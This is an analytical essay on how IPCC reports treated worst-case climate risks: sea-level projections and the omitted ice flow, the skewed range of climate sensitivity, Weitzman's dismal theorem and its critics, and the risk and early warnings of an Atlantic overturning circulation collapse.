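The range that newspapers quoted, 0.18 to 0.59 m, runs from the bottom of AR4's lowest scenario to the top of its highest. On the blog RealClimate (2007), Stefan Rahmstorf worked out the best estimates behind the highest scenario: 28 cm from thermal expansion, 12 cm from glaciers, minus 3 cm from the surface of the ice sheets and plus 3 cm from their flow. So in AR4's warmest scenario, Greenland and Antarctica together added nothing to sea level by the 2090s.

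The authors also calculated that the total would be 2 cm lower if the recent acceleration in ice flow faded away. They said they could not judge whether fading, steady or growing flow was most likely. Growing flow would add 8 cm at the middle of its range. Leaving out both fading and growth therefore lowered the average outcome, unless the authors thought fading was about four times as likely as growth, and it lowered the worst outcomes by more.

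The assessment omitted a process that its authors knew about, and including it would have made the outlook worse, but the Summary for Policymakers disclosed the omission. The table's heading stated that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text below it explained that faster flow could add 10 to 20 cm to the upper figures, that larger values were possible, and that the authors could give neither a best estimate nor an upper bound.

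Rahmstorf gave two other reasons why the true upper limit might be higher. First, the Summary's temperature range went up to 6.4°C because it included the extra warming from carbon that soils and oceans release as they warm, but the sea-level range beside it left this out and covered warming only up to 5.2°C. He estimated that including it would add roughly 15 cm. Second, the models had produced a rise of 1.2 mm a year for 1961–2003, when the actual rise was 1.8 mm a year. Adding 20 cm for ice flow and 15 cm for carbon to the Summary's upper limit of 59 cm gives 94 cm, before any correction for the models' underestimate of past rise. Rahmstorf concluded that nobody could rule out a rise of more than a metre.

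He was also a member of the German delegation that approved the Summary in Paris, and his account of the meeting doesn't fit the usual story of governments weakening the science. The Germans proposed removing the ice-flow guess from the table, which would have lowered the numbers slightly but made clear exactly what they covered. No one supported the proposal, partly because, the IPCC authors said, they could not recalculate the figures quickly enough. He and others also tried, without success, to have the Summary mention that the models had underestimated past sea-level rise. The chapter in the full report did mention it, and warned that the gap "may imply an underestimate in projections". Readers of the Summary therefore missed a warning that a government delegation had wanted to include.

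### Did the upper limit really fall?

The 2001 report had a top figure of 88 cm, and many journalists reported that the IPCC had cut its worst case to 59 cm in AR4. Some reported 43 cm, which came from the middle of a range in an earlier draft. Rahmstorf showed that most of the apparent cut came from differences in how the two reports calculated their ranges. Without its extra allowance for uncertainty about ice on land, the 2001 figure was 70 cm. Ending the calculation in 2095 instead of 2100 lowers it by 5 cm, and using AR4's narrower 90% interval lowers it by another 3 cm. The result is 62 cm, compared with AR4's 59 cm.

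So the scientists had hardly changed their minds about the parts they could model, and they were less sure than before about the ice. Because the report moved that uncertainty from its numbers into its text, it looked like good news even though the scientists were more worried. The 88 cm figure also excluded a collapse in West Antarctica, which the 2001 report considered too unlikely.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) centred their criticism on this in *The Limits of Consensus*. They argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement draws attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers then anchor on the numbers they see. The 2001 Summary had given a figure for West Antarctica's possible long-term contribution to sea level, but AR4's physical-science Summary did not mention that ice sheet by name. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the IPCC could have explored the uncertainty without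 a working model, by extrapolating from past observations or asking specialists for their probabilities.

In January 2008 several AR4 authors, led by Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired Working Group I, replied that the critics had made "several misleading statements" (letter as reproduced in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report*, 2008). According to Skeptical Science, they pointed out that AR4 had openly stated that there was no consensus on how large the fast processes could be. In their *Response* (2008), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues did not dispute that the caveats were there. They objected that readers notice a number in a prominent table but not a qualification in the text, and that people kept citing 59 cm as the maximum.

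Both sides were right about what the Summary contained, but the press coverage supports the critics' view of how people would read it. Authors who publish a table whose largest number is 0.59 metres should expect readers to treat that number as the upper bound, even if the text below says they cannot give one.

### Inside the author group

*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) used Jessica O'Reilly's interviews with the scientists involved to reconstruct how the group reached its decision. The authors agreed that new data were the main cause. The observations had discredited the models, and nothing had replaced them.

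The way the IPCC had organised the work made things worse. Earlier reports had dealt with sea level in a single chapter, but AR4 split it among four. Different people wrote about the West Antarctic ice sheet's past, present and future, and many of them had not worked together before, so no single team was responsible for a coherent account of it. O'Reilly and colleagues also mention the panel's higher public profile as a factor.

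Two comparisons in the study suggest that the IPCC's rules did not force the decision. In the same report, the scientists who assessed climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, also faced widely differing estimates, and they published the whole spread. Working Group II gave a range of outcomes for the long-term contribution of the two ice sheets together and stated its confidence in them. The scientists who projected sea level could have done something similar.

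The interviews also undercut part of the criticism from 2007. No one whom O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed about the case mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, and the researchers accept that the assessment's authors may have been right not to force one. This is a notable concession because Oppenheimer, who co-wrote the study, had blamed the drive for consensus five years earlier. A number can be missing because a group insists on agreement, or because it respects its disagreement and has no procedure for publishing it. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer also helped write the paper that proposed the least-drama hypothesis, so the two works are not independent readings of the episode.

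Judith Curry, a climatologist who has often criticised the IPCC for overconfidence, reached a compatible view in her commentary on the study. She saw no "shenanigans" by the scientists, but faulted the 2001 report for being too sure that the ice was stable and AR4 for not explaining plainly what had changed. She would have published every plausible estimate, including the back-of-the-envelope ones.

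Asking specialists might not have produced a very different table. A 2002 survey, which O'Reilly cites in her slides for *The Future of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet*, gave a 5% chance of rapid disintegration within 200 years. If the risk were spread evenly, that would be about 2.5% per century, which agrees with the 2001 report's "very unlikely". A range that covers the middle 90% of outcomes can correctly leave out a 2.5% chance of disaster. The survey would therefore have added a warning about this unlikely outcome, but it need not have changed the published range. It also predates most of the observations that alarmed glaciologists, who might have given a higher figure by 2006.

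### AR5 and the 2019 special report

Over the next few years many researchers published higher figures. In 2010 RealClimate listed four broad assessments and six papers that all found the sea could rise by more than a metre by 2100. Rahmstorf co-wrote two of the papers. Several of the six extrapolated from the past relation between temperature and sea level, without modelling the ice.

AR5 restored ice flow to the main projections. Its likely range was 0.52 to 0.98 m for the highest emissions and 0.28 to 0.61 m for low emissions. RealClimate (2013) called these projections "much higher and more credible" than AR4's, though possibly still a bit conservative. Part of the change from AR4 was in how the range was labelled. *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* (Slangen, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) explains that AR5 described the spread covering 90% of model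 results as only likely, because its authors suspected that the models shared faults. AR4 had published the same kind of spread without a stated likelihood.

AR5 put the likely contribution from changes in Antarctic ice flow at between −2 and 18.5 cm. It said that only the collapse of parts of the ice sheet resting below sea level could push the total well above the likely range this century, and it had medium confidence that this would add no more than several tenths of a metre. When a journalist at *Science* described a rise of one metre as the worst case, Church, Clark and colleagues, who had written the chapter, sent a letter stressing that the top of a likely range is not an upper limit and that science could not yet supply one. Readers had made the same mistake six years earlier with a weaker estimate, 59 cm.

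AR5 also excluded an available expert elicitation on the ice sheets because, according to Slangen and colleagues, nobody had recorded how the specialists reached their figures, so a projection based on them could not have been traced back to physical evidence. Requiring such a record is reasonable for a report that depends on showing its sources, but it gives less weight to processes that are harder to model, and for ice flow most of the unmodelled possibilities were bad.

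In 2019 the IPCC published a special report on the ocean and cryosphere, the frozen parts of the Earth. Its sea-level chapter (Oppenheimer et al.) kept AR5's projections except for Antarctic ice flow, which it re-estimated using newer models in which ice loss depends on how much the world warms. This raised the sea-level projection for high emissions and lowered it for low emissions. Slangen and colleagues caution that the new method may have exaggerated the contrast, because two of the models left out the extra snowfall that comes with warming. The chapter left a prominent model of collapsing ice cliffs out of its main projections because the model melted the surface too fast, which made its timing and amount of ice loss doubtful.

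Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published a new elicitation the same year, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. They asked 22 specialists to give probabilities for how much the ice sheets would raise sea level, and gave more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. For a world 5°C warmer, the median estimate was 51 cm by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm.

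The high-emissions projections can be compared once they cover roughly the same period. AR5 and the special report both measure sea level rise from the 1986–2005 average to 2100. AR4's period is about as long but starts and ends about five years earlier. Shifting it forward, using AR4's own rates for the 2090s, adds about 3 cm to the top of its range and almost nothing to the bottom.

| Source | Rise by 2100, high emissions (m) | What the range covers |
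|---|---|---|
| AR4 (2007), adjusted | 0.26 to 0.62 | 90% of model results, no likelihood given |
| AR5 (2013) | 0.52 to 0.98 | likely (at least 66%) |
| Special report (2019) | 0.61 to 1.10 | likely (at least 66%) |
| Bamber and colleagues (2019) | 0.79 to 1.74 | middle 66% of the experts' combined judgement |

The top of the range rose by 36 cm between AR4 and AR5 and by another 12 cm in the 2019 special report. AR4's figure was evidently too low by the standards of these later reports. The two increases look like slow acceptance of bad news, but the pattern did not continue in AR6, whose central estimate for high emissions was 6 cm above AR5's and 4 cm below the special report's.

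The gap between the IPCC and the specialists in Bamber's group is bigger than any of these revisions. The specialists gave a one in six chance of more than 1.74 m. The special report implies the same chance of more than 1.10 m, if the third of the probability outside its likely range is split evenly between higher and lower values. The comparison is close to fair because both works appeared in 2019 and could draw on nearly the same literature. However, the specialists assumed 5°C of warming, which is somewhat more than the central projection for the IPCC's highest scenario, and they measured from 2000, which makes a difference of about a centimetre.

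Scientists' fear of sounding alarming does not easily explain this gap. Oppenheimer, the first author of the IPCC chapter, also helped write the elicitation study, and the chapter suggested that planners with a low tolerance for risk might use the specialists' figures. The IPCC's headline range was narrower because it gave priority to models. The elicitation may itself be too pessimistic, since the specialists had just seen the dramatic results on ice cliffs. AR6 went further and combined the elicitation with an improved ice-cliff model in a separate low-confidence projection, which underlies its storyline of about 2 m of sea level rise.

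### Right totals and wrong parts

Slangen and colleagues compared AR5's sea-level projections, which begin in 2007, with measurements up to 2018. The total rise was close to the centre of the projections, as were the contributions from Greenland, Antarctica and the expansion of seawater. Glaciers contributed less than AR5's central projection, but this error was partly cancelled by changes in the water that people store on land or pump from beneath it, which contributed more, at a rate near the top of the likely range.

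More than half of those years had already passed when AR5 came out, and the rate of ice-sheet loss at the time was already known. The match is still reassuring about the models, which have improved a lot. According to the 2019 special report, models could explain only 51% of the sea level rise observed between 1901 and 1990, but 91% for 1971–2015 and 99% for 2006–2015. The match cannot test the chance of a collapse later in the century, since hardly anyone expected one by 2018.

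Over three decades, the 1996 report that Törnqvist and Dangendorf checked got the total sea level rise nearly right but the ice sheets' contribution wrong. That error matters to a planner who needs a figure for 2100, because the sources of the rise have very different limits. According to figures Rahmstorf gave in 2007, the world's glaciers outside Greenland and Antarctica contain enough ice to raise sea level by only another 15 to 37 cm, while the ice sheets contain enough for many metres. A forecast that attributes some of the rise to the wrong source can therefore be accurate for 30 years and still miss most of the danger.

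Several current and former IPCC authors argued in 2020 that the projections were still skewed in this way. ICCI's *Sea-level Rise by 2100 Could Exceed IPCC Projections Under High Emissions Scenarios* summarises their view that outcomes above the projected range were far more likely than outcomes below it.

Newer research on the ice gives reasons for both less and more concern. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues simulated Thwaites Glacier, one of the largest in West Antarctica, without its ice shelf. In the simulation, the exposed ice thinned and sped up quickly enough to prevent runaway collapse of its cliffs this century. This makes the most extreme projections for 2100 less credible, but it does not reduce the risk of slower retreat across a sloping bed. In 2025 Naomi Ochwat and colleagues reported that Hektoria Glacier, on the Antarctic Peninsula, had retreated about 8 km in two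 months in late 2022. They attributed the speed to a flat bed that let thinning ice lift off and break up all at once. If the ice was resting on the bed, as they believe, this was the fastest retreat of grounded ice measured in modern times. Other glaciologists suspect that the ice was already floating, which would make the retreat much less unusual.

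## Climate sensitivity and fat tails

AR4's main sea-level range left out faster ice flow, but every IPCC assessment has included a range for climate sensitivity, so readers can check how the panel has treated the upper end. The range dates from 1979, when the US meteorologist Jules Charney suggested 1.5 to 4.5°C. He relied largely on the world's first two global climate models, one of which gave 2°C and the other 4°C, according to *Why low-end 'climate sensitivity' can now be ruled out* (Forster, Hausfather and colleagues, 2020).

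### Why the upper tail is long

Doubling carbon dioxide would, on its own, warm the surface by about 1.2°C. That warming causes changes that alter the climate further. Snow and ice melt, and the darker surface beneath absorbs more sunlight. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Clouds also change, and models differ more on clouds than on anything else.

Let f be the total feedback, the share of any warming that comes back as further warming. If f is 0.65, the first 1.2°C produces another 0.78°C, which produces another 0.51°C, and so on. The sum of all these steps is

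sensitivity = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

which in this case comes to 3.4°C. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, used this formula to explain the long upper tail. They illustrated it with a bell curve for f that has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which is typical of climate models. Equal steps in f then give very unequal steps in temperature:

| Total feedback f | Climate sensitivity |
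|---|---|
| 0.39 (two standard deviations below the mean) | 2.0°C |
| 0.52 (one below) | 2.5°C |
| 0.65 (mean) | 3.4°C |
| 0.78 (one above) | 5.5°C |
| 0.91 (two above) | 13.3°C |

If the estimate of f is one standard deviation too high, the true sensitivity is 0.9°C below the central estimate, but if it is too low by the same amount, the true sensitivity is 2.0°C above it. These figures give a 26% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C and a 6% chance that it exceeds 8°C. The extreme end of the tail is partly an artefact of using a bell curve for f, which allows f to reach 1, where the formula gives infinite warming. If physics kept f below 0.9, sensitivity could not exceed 12°C.

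The formula also shows why high values are hard to rule out by measurement. A sensitivity of 8°C needs an f of 0.85, and one of 13°C needs an f of 0.91, so a small error in f can change the estimate by 5°C. The IPCC made a similar point in AR4, noting that once sensitivity is high, raising it further barely changes most of the things scientists can observe.

Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of feedbacks would do little to reduce uncertainty about climate sensitivity. For example, cutting the standard deviation of f from 0.20 to 0.10 leaves the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8°C at about 18%. Hannart and colleagues (2009) objected that, within the same framework, less uncertainty about feedbacks narrows the range of sensitivity almost in proportion. Their objection holds if the improvement is large enough. Halving the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.065 shrinks the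 middle 68% of the distribution from 2.5–5.5°C to 2.9–4.2°C and cuts the chance of exceeding 4.5°C from 26% to 10%. Other researchers doubted that the distribution was so skewed, but Roe and Armour (2011) point out that observations and simulations both produce strongly skewed estimates.

### The IPCC's ranges

| Assessment | Likely range | Other statements |
|---|---|---|
| First three reports (1990–2001) | 1.5 to 4.5°C | no calibrated probability |
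| AR4 (2007) | 2.0 to 4.5°C | best estimate about 3°C; values well above 4.5°C not excluded |
| AR5 (2013) | 1.5 to 4.5°C | no best estimate; very unlikely above 6°C |
| AR6 (2021) | 2.5 to 4.0°C | best estimate 3°C; very likely 2.0 to 5.0°C |

The upper limit stayed at 4.5°C through five reports and then fell, while the lower limit rose, fell and rose again. This pattern looks more like anchoring than like a panel slowly admitting bad news. Brysse and colleagues use climate sensitivity as an example, noting that an early estimate of 3°C will tend to persist until there is strong evidence against it.

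By 2013, estimates from the observed temperature record pointed to about 2°C, while models and studies of individual feedbacks supported the upper part of Charney's range. AR5 lowered the bottom of the range and gave no best estimate. A footnote quoted by Pearce (2013) cited "a lack of agreement on values" between lines of evidence. In this case, disagreement led the group to publish a wider range rather than only the part everyone accepted. Later research suggested that the low estimates were misleading, partly because feedbacks may have been weaker in recent decades than they will be in the long run.

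Most of the narrowing since then comes from *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), a four-year project by Sherwood, Webb and 23 colleagues. It combined studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the 19th century, and evidence about ancient climates. The recent record is strong evidence against low values, because the world has already warmed by about 1°C without a doubling of carbon dioxide, but weak evidence against high ones, because nobody knows exactly how much warming air pollution has masked. The best evidence against high values comes from the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago. The planet was then 3 to 7°C colder than today, and a very high sensitivity should have made it colder still.

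Combining such evidence can narrow a range considerably. If each of three independent lines of evidence favours a sensitivity of 3°C over 6°C by three to one, together they favour it by 27 to one. But if the same hidden mistake lies behind all three, the true odds may be little better than three to one. Sherwood and colleagues looked for shared mistakes and found one that mattered, about where on the planet warming occurs. Allowing for it only slightly widened the 90% range based on feedbacks and recent warming, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. Adding evidence from ancient climates lowered the upper end substantially.

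"An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence" (2020) gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C in its main calculation. The upper end depends on what researchers assume before they look at the evidence. The main calculation began by treating all strengths of each feedback as equally plausible. Because sensitivity is proportional to 1/(1−f), where f is the total feedback, this gives high sensitivities little initial weight. Treating all sensitivities up to 20°C as equally plausible instead, with the same evidence, raised the top of the 66% range from 3.9 to 4.5°C and the top of the 90% range from 4.7 to 5.7°C. The paper describes this alternative as harder to defend, because it requires assuming in advance that feedbacks tend to cancel each other out.

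AR6's likely range of 2.5 to 4.0°C and very likely range of 2.0 to 5.0°C are both a little wider at each end than those of the main calculation. Writing the assessment therefore did not trim the tail of its most important source, although AR6's upper limit is below the 5.7°C of the more pessimistic test. AR6 also narrowed its range while the spread among the newest climate models was growing, with some reaching higher sensitivities than the previous generation, as *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* (2024) notes. Evidence from past climates was a good reason for this, and it counted against models with very low sensitivities too, though a critic could still say that AR6 ignored alarming models. Forster and colleagues nevertheless recommended keeping the high-sensitivity models for assessing risks, and AR6 included a high-warming storyline.

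### The models that warmed by more than 8°C

The best-known evidence for very high sensitivities comes from *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response* (Stainforth, Aina and colleagues, 2005), for which volunteers ran many versions of one climate model on their home computers. The researchers varied six settings that control clouds and rain, giving each two or three values that specialists considered plausible. After they removed faulty and unstable runs, 408 versions remained, with sensitivities from 1.9 to 11.5°C. About 17 of them, or 4.2%, exceeded 8°C. All the versions reproduced the present climate about as well as other leading models.

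The 4.2% is the share of model versions with a sensitivity above 8°C, and it depends on which settings Stainforth and colleagues chose to vary. Leaving out the changes to one setting raised the share to 4.9%, and leaving out the changes to another lowered it to zero. They wrote that they could not provide an objective probability distribution. Brysse and colleagues nonetheless describe the result as "a probability of nearly 5%" that sensitivity exceeds 8°C, and complain that AR4 did little to pursue the physical implications.

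AR4 did discuss the experiment, and reported that some, but not all, of the high-sensitivity versions matched observations poorly, so very high values remained possible. The complaint is stronger about the consequences of high sensitivity. Brysse and colleagues note that the most comprehensive study of what high sensitivity would do to societies and ecosystems considered 4°C of warming, half of what a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause if sensitivity were 8°C.

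### An 18% chance above 4.5°C?

People who warn about the tail can also overstate it. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a call for research into climate catastrophes, cites AR6 for an 18% probability that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. AR6's own ranges imply about half that. If the probability outside each range splits evenly between the two ends, sensitivity has a 17% chance of exceeding 4.0°C and a 5% chance of exceeding 5.0°C. A smooth curve through those points gives roughly a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C.

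The IPCC's *Technical Summary* for AR6 warns that the probability outside the likely range need not be split evenly between the two ends, so an 18% chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C is not strictly impossible. But more than half of the probability outside that range would have to lie above 4.5°C, not counting any between 4.0 and 4.5°C.

The number probably comes from the 2020 project. In their article about it, Forster and colleagues gave "a 6-18% chance" that sensitivity is above 4.5°C. The 6% fits the main calculation, and the 18% is close to the 17% that comes from treating all sensitivities as equally plausible at the start. Kemp and colleagues cite the project in the same paragraph, so they seem to have taken the top of its range and attributed it to the IPCC.

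### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 that climate sensitivity is about 4.5°C, well above AR6's best estimate. In their view, air pollution had been offsetting more warming than the IPCC assumed, which would mean that greenhouse gases have a stronger effect. Part of their case was that the planet has been absorbing more sunlight as the air has become cleaner.

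Satellites show a marked increase in absorbed sunlight this century, and earlier model studies attributed about half of it to falling pollution. Park and Soden (2025), in *Negligible contribution from aerosols to recent trends in Earth’s energy imbalance*, found from observations that changes in airborne particles contributed almost nothing, because the southern hemisphere gained about as many from wildfires and volcanoes as the northern hemisphere lost through falling pollution. This weakens Hansen's argument about the recent trend, but sensitivity could still be high if the extra absorption occurred because clouds reflect less sunlight as the world warms.

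Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, estimated a moderate value from the proportion of ice in clouds, which affects how much sunlight they reflect. One such study should not change the overall estimate much. When Sherwood and colleagues added constraints from present-day observations to their calculation, the range shifted by only 0.1°C.

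### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) formalized his argument that tail risks can dominate cost–benefit calculations. He used 22 studies cited in AR4 to estimate a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C and a 1% chance of one above 10°C. When he included the carbon that warming might release from soils and the seabed, he raised these to a 5% chance above 10°C and a 1% chance above 20°C. His first estimates now look too high, since AR6's very likely range leaves about a 5% chance above 5.0°C. But his main result, which he called the dismal theorem, does not depend on these numbers.

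The argument begins with a bell curve for the growth of future consumption, measured on a logarithmic scale so that each halving counts as an equal step down. If economists knew the curve's width, terrible outcomes would become rare so quickly that they would add little to the expected loss. But economists have to estimate the width from limited data, and they can't rule out that the curve is much wider than they estimate. Averaging over all possible widths produces a polynomial tail, in which the chance of an outcome falls only as a power of its distance from the centre.

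Suppose someone knows the average of a quantity but has to estimate its spread from nine measurements. The chance that the next value will be more than five estimated standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 2,700. If the spread were known exactly, the chance would be 1 in 3.5 million. More measurements make the tail thinner, but it remains polynomial for any finite number of them.

The theorem also makes the standard assumption that an extra dollar adds more to the utility, or well-being, of people who have less. In a common version, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. Economists calculate each outcome's contribution to the expected value of an extra dollar by multiplying the dollar's value in that outcome by the outcome's probability. The table shows these contributions for two illustrative tails. If k is the number of times consumption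 halves, the thin tail's probability is proportional to 1/2^(k²), as in a bell curve, and the polynomial tail's to 1/k⁴.

| Times consumption halves | Value of an extra dollar | Contribution with a thin tail | Contribution with a polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.004 | 1 |
| 8 | 65,536 | almost 0 | 16 |
| 16 | 4.3 billion | almost 0 | 65,536 |

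With the thin tail, the contributions shrink and their sum is finite, but with the polynomial tail they eventually grow without limit, so the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite. Taken literally, this means people today should give up almost everything to leave a little more to their descendants.

But eight halvings leave 0.4% of today's consumption, and sixteen leave 0.0015%. Nobody could live on that, so the infinity comes from outcomes in which everyone has died. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, objected that a society with such preferences would spend any amount to avoid even a tiny chance of zero consumption. He agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distribution, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions.

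Robert Pindyck, another economist, argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that it makes little sense for the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit. Any ceiling on that value keeps its expected value finite, even if the tail is fat. If the ceiling in the table were 256, the last two contributions from the polynomial tail would fall to 0.06 and 0.004. Pindyck also showed that, with a ceiling, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending on cutting emissions than a fat-tailed one.

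Weitzman anticipated part of this criticism, and his paper makes the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, linked to how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death. The answer then depends heavily on that minimum, which economists have little evidence for choosing. The critics are right that the infinity comes from an implausible assumption about utility, but removing that assumption does not give economists a reliable estimate.

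The theorem also requires economic losses to have a polynomial tail, which a long tail in climate sensitivity does not produce by itself. Extreme warming would have to cause equally extreme losses, and people would have to keep emitting greenhouse gases while evidence of very high sensitivity accumulated.

A more modest version of Weitzman's argument does not depend on any of this. Suppose damage rises with the fourth power of warming, so 6°C does 16 times as much damage as 3°C. A 5% chance of 6°C then adds as much to expected damage as an 80% chance of 3°C, and someone who planned only for AR6's very likely range would leave out the 6°C case.

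## Tipping points and the Atlantic overturning circulation

Climate sensitivity describes warming that grows steadily with carbon dioxide, but some parts of the climate may change little for a long time and then shift a great deal. The IPCC defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Researchers have argued most about the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north through the Atlantic. In the seas around Greenland and Norway, the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink and returns south at depth. The heat it gives off keeps northwestern Europe mild.

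### How the salt feedback works

Salt makes water denser, so the salt that the current brings north helps the water there sink. If rain or melting ice dilutes the northern Atlantic, less water sinks and the current slows. A slower current brings less salt, which makes the north even fresher. In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel showed with a very simple model that this feedback can give the ocean two stable circulations under the same conditions.

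His model has two boxes of water, a warm one in the tropics and a cold one in the north. The temperature difference drives the flow and the salinity difference opposes it. Let the flow q be 1 when no extra fresh water enters the north, and let s be the opposing effect of salinity, so that q = 1 − s. Fresh water entering the north at a rate F increases s, and the current reduces it at a rate q × s by carrying salt north. The flow is steady when the two balance:

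F = q × (1 − q)

The right-hand side has a maximum of 0.25, when q is 0.5. If F exceeds 0.25, the strong circulation has no steady state.

| Fresh water F | Steady flow q | Speed of recovery from a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| just above 0.25 | about −0.2 (weak and reversed) | – |

Returning F to 0.24 would not restore the strong flow, because a weak reversed flow is also steady at 0.24. In this model, the current recovers only when the extra fresh water stops altogether.

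Most attempts to predict a collapse rely on the last column. At F = 0.24 the current takes five times as long to recover from a disturbance as it does at F = 0, an effect called critical slowing down. Before the current tips, random weather therefore pushes it further from its average (higher variance), and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation).

### From "very unlikely" to "medium confidence"

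The IPCC's 2001 report noted that no model projected a complete shutdown by 2100, but gave no likelihood. Later reports did grade the risk:

| Report | Judgement about this century |
|---|---|
| AR4 (2007) | a large abrupt transition is very unlikely |
| AR5 (2013) | an abrupt transition or collapse is very unlikely |
| Special report on the ocean (2019) | a collapse is very unlikely (medium confidence) |
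| AR6 (2021) | medium confidence that there will not be an abrupt collapse |

*Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) states that the earlier judgements relied on the absence of a collapse in model projections. AR6 expressed less confidence in that evidence, judging that tuning and other errors made the models unrealistically stable. The models also left out the growing flow of meltwater from Greenland.

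AR5 called a collapse "very unlikely", meaning a probability of at most 10%, so someone who stood to lose $100 billion from one could calculate an expected loss of at most $10 billion. AR6 gives no such limit, but it describes the evidence more honestly, because agreement among models with the same fault is a poor basis for a probability. The change also fits the IPCC's guidance on when authors should state a likelihood. AR6 could still have followed the 2019 report, which used both scales in one sentence to give the models' result and rate its reliability.

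AR6's sentence also covers less than it seems to, because in IPCC usage an abrupt change takes less than about 30 years. The sentence would still be correct if the AMOC passed a tipping point in 2060 and took 80 years to collapse. The 2019 report covered a longer period and judged a collapse by 2300 about as likely as not under high emissions.

### Predicting the year of collapse

*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) was the most widely reported challenge to the IPCC. Scientists have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, so the paper uses sea surface temperatures in the subpolar North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a proxy. It subtracts twice the change in the global average to remove the effect of general warming.

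"Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation" found that both variance and autocorrelation had risen above their normal range by about 1970. The paper then assumed that the current had been moving at a steady pace since 1924 towards a threshold like the one in Stommel's model, and calculated when the current would reach it. The best estimate was 2065, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109. Many news reports carried the original range, 2025 to 2095, which the journal later corrected.

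The 95% range is valid only if the assumptions behind it are roughly right. When Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted the global average once, as an earlier study had done, the best estimate moved to 2123 and the range to 2075–2288. They preferred to subtract it twice because the result better matched a separate estimate of the current's decline between 1957 and 2004. That is a sensible reason, but a date that one such choice moves by 58 years is not much use for planning. A follow-up, *Fingerprinting the AMOC and predicting a collapse*, notes that several other proxies also show early-warning signals. This makes it more likely that something has changed in the North Atlantic but does little to support a particular date.

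Early-warning statistics can mislead, and they need long records. In the simplest theory, the variance equals σ²/2α, where σ² measures how strongly the weather disturbs the current and α is the speed of recovery. Halving α doubles the variance, but so does doubling σ², which does not bring the current closer to tipping. Autocorrelation depends only on α, so it can distinguish the two cases, but it needs more data. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated that when 50 years of data would be enough to detect a rise in variance, detecting a rise in autocorrelation would take about 75. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years' warning of a collapse in a full climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

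A current close to its threshold may also tip early because of a random fluctuation. Or it may tip because conditions change too quickly for it to adjust, even if it would have withstood the same change at a slower pace. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) tested the usual indicators on simulations of this second kind of tipping and found that they tended to give false alarms in runs where the circulation recovered.

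### A collapse in a full climate model

In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) weakened an argument sceptics had been able to make for decades, that tipping was a product of oversimplified models. They added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a complex climate model, increasing the flow so slowly that it took 2,200 simulated years to reach 0.66 sverdrups (1 Sv is a million cubic metres per second). They kept greenhouse gases at pre-industrial levels.

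In a climate model simulation, the AMOC weakened gradually to about 10 Sv over 1,750 years and then fell to 2 Sv within a century. During that century the flow of fresh water rose by only 0.03 Sv, so feedback caused most of the fall. Several European cities cooled by 5 to 15°C, and in parts of the Amazon the wet and dry seasons swapped places.

The simulation can't show when the real current might tip. To cause the collapse, the researchers needed a flow of fresh water about 80 times the present melt rate of the Greenland ice sheet. They think this is far too much, because the model has a known error at the southern edge of the Atlantic. At the start of the simulation, the model's AMOC carried fresh water into the Atlantic. If such a current slows, less fresh water comes in, the Atlantic gets saltier and the current tends to recover. Measurements indicate that the real AMOC carries fresh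 water out, so a slowdown would leave more of it behind and weaken the current further. Many climate models share this error, which is the best reason to think they make the AMOC too stable.

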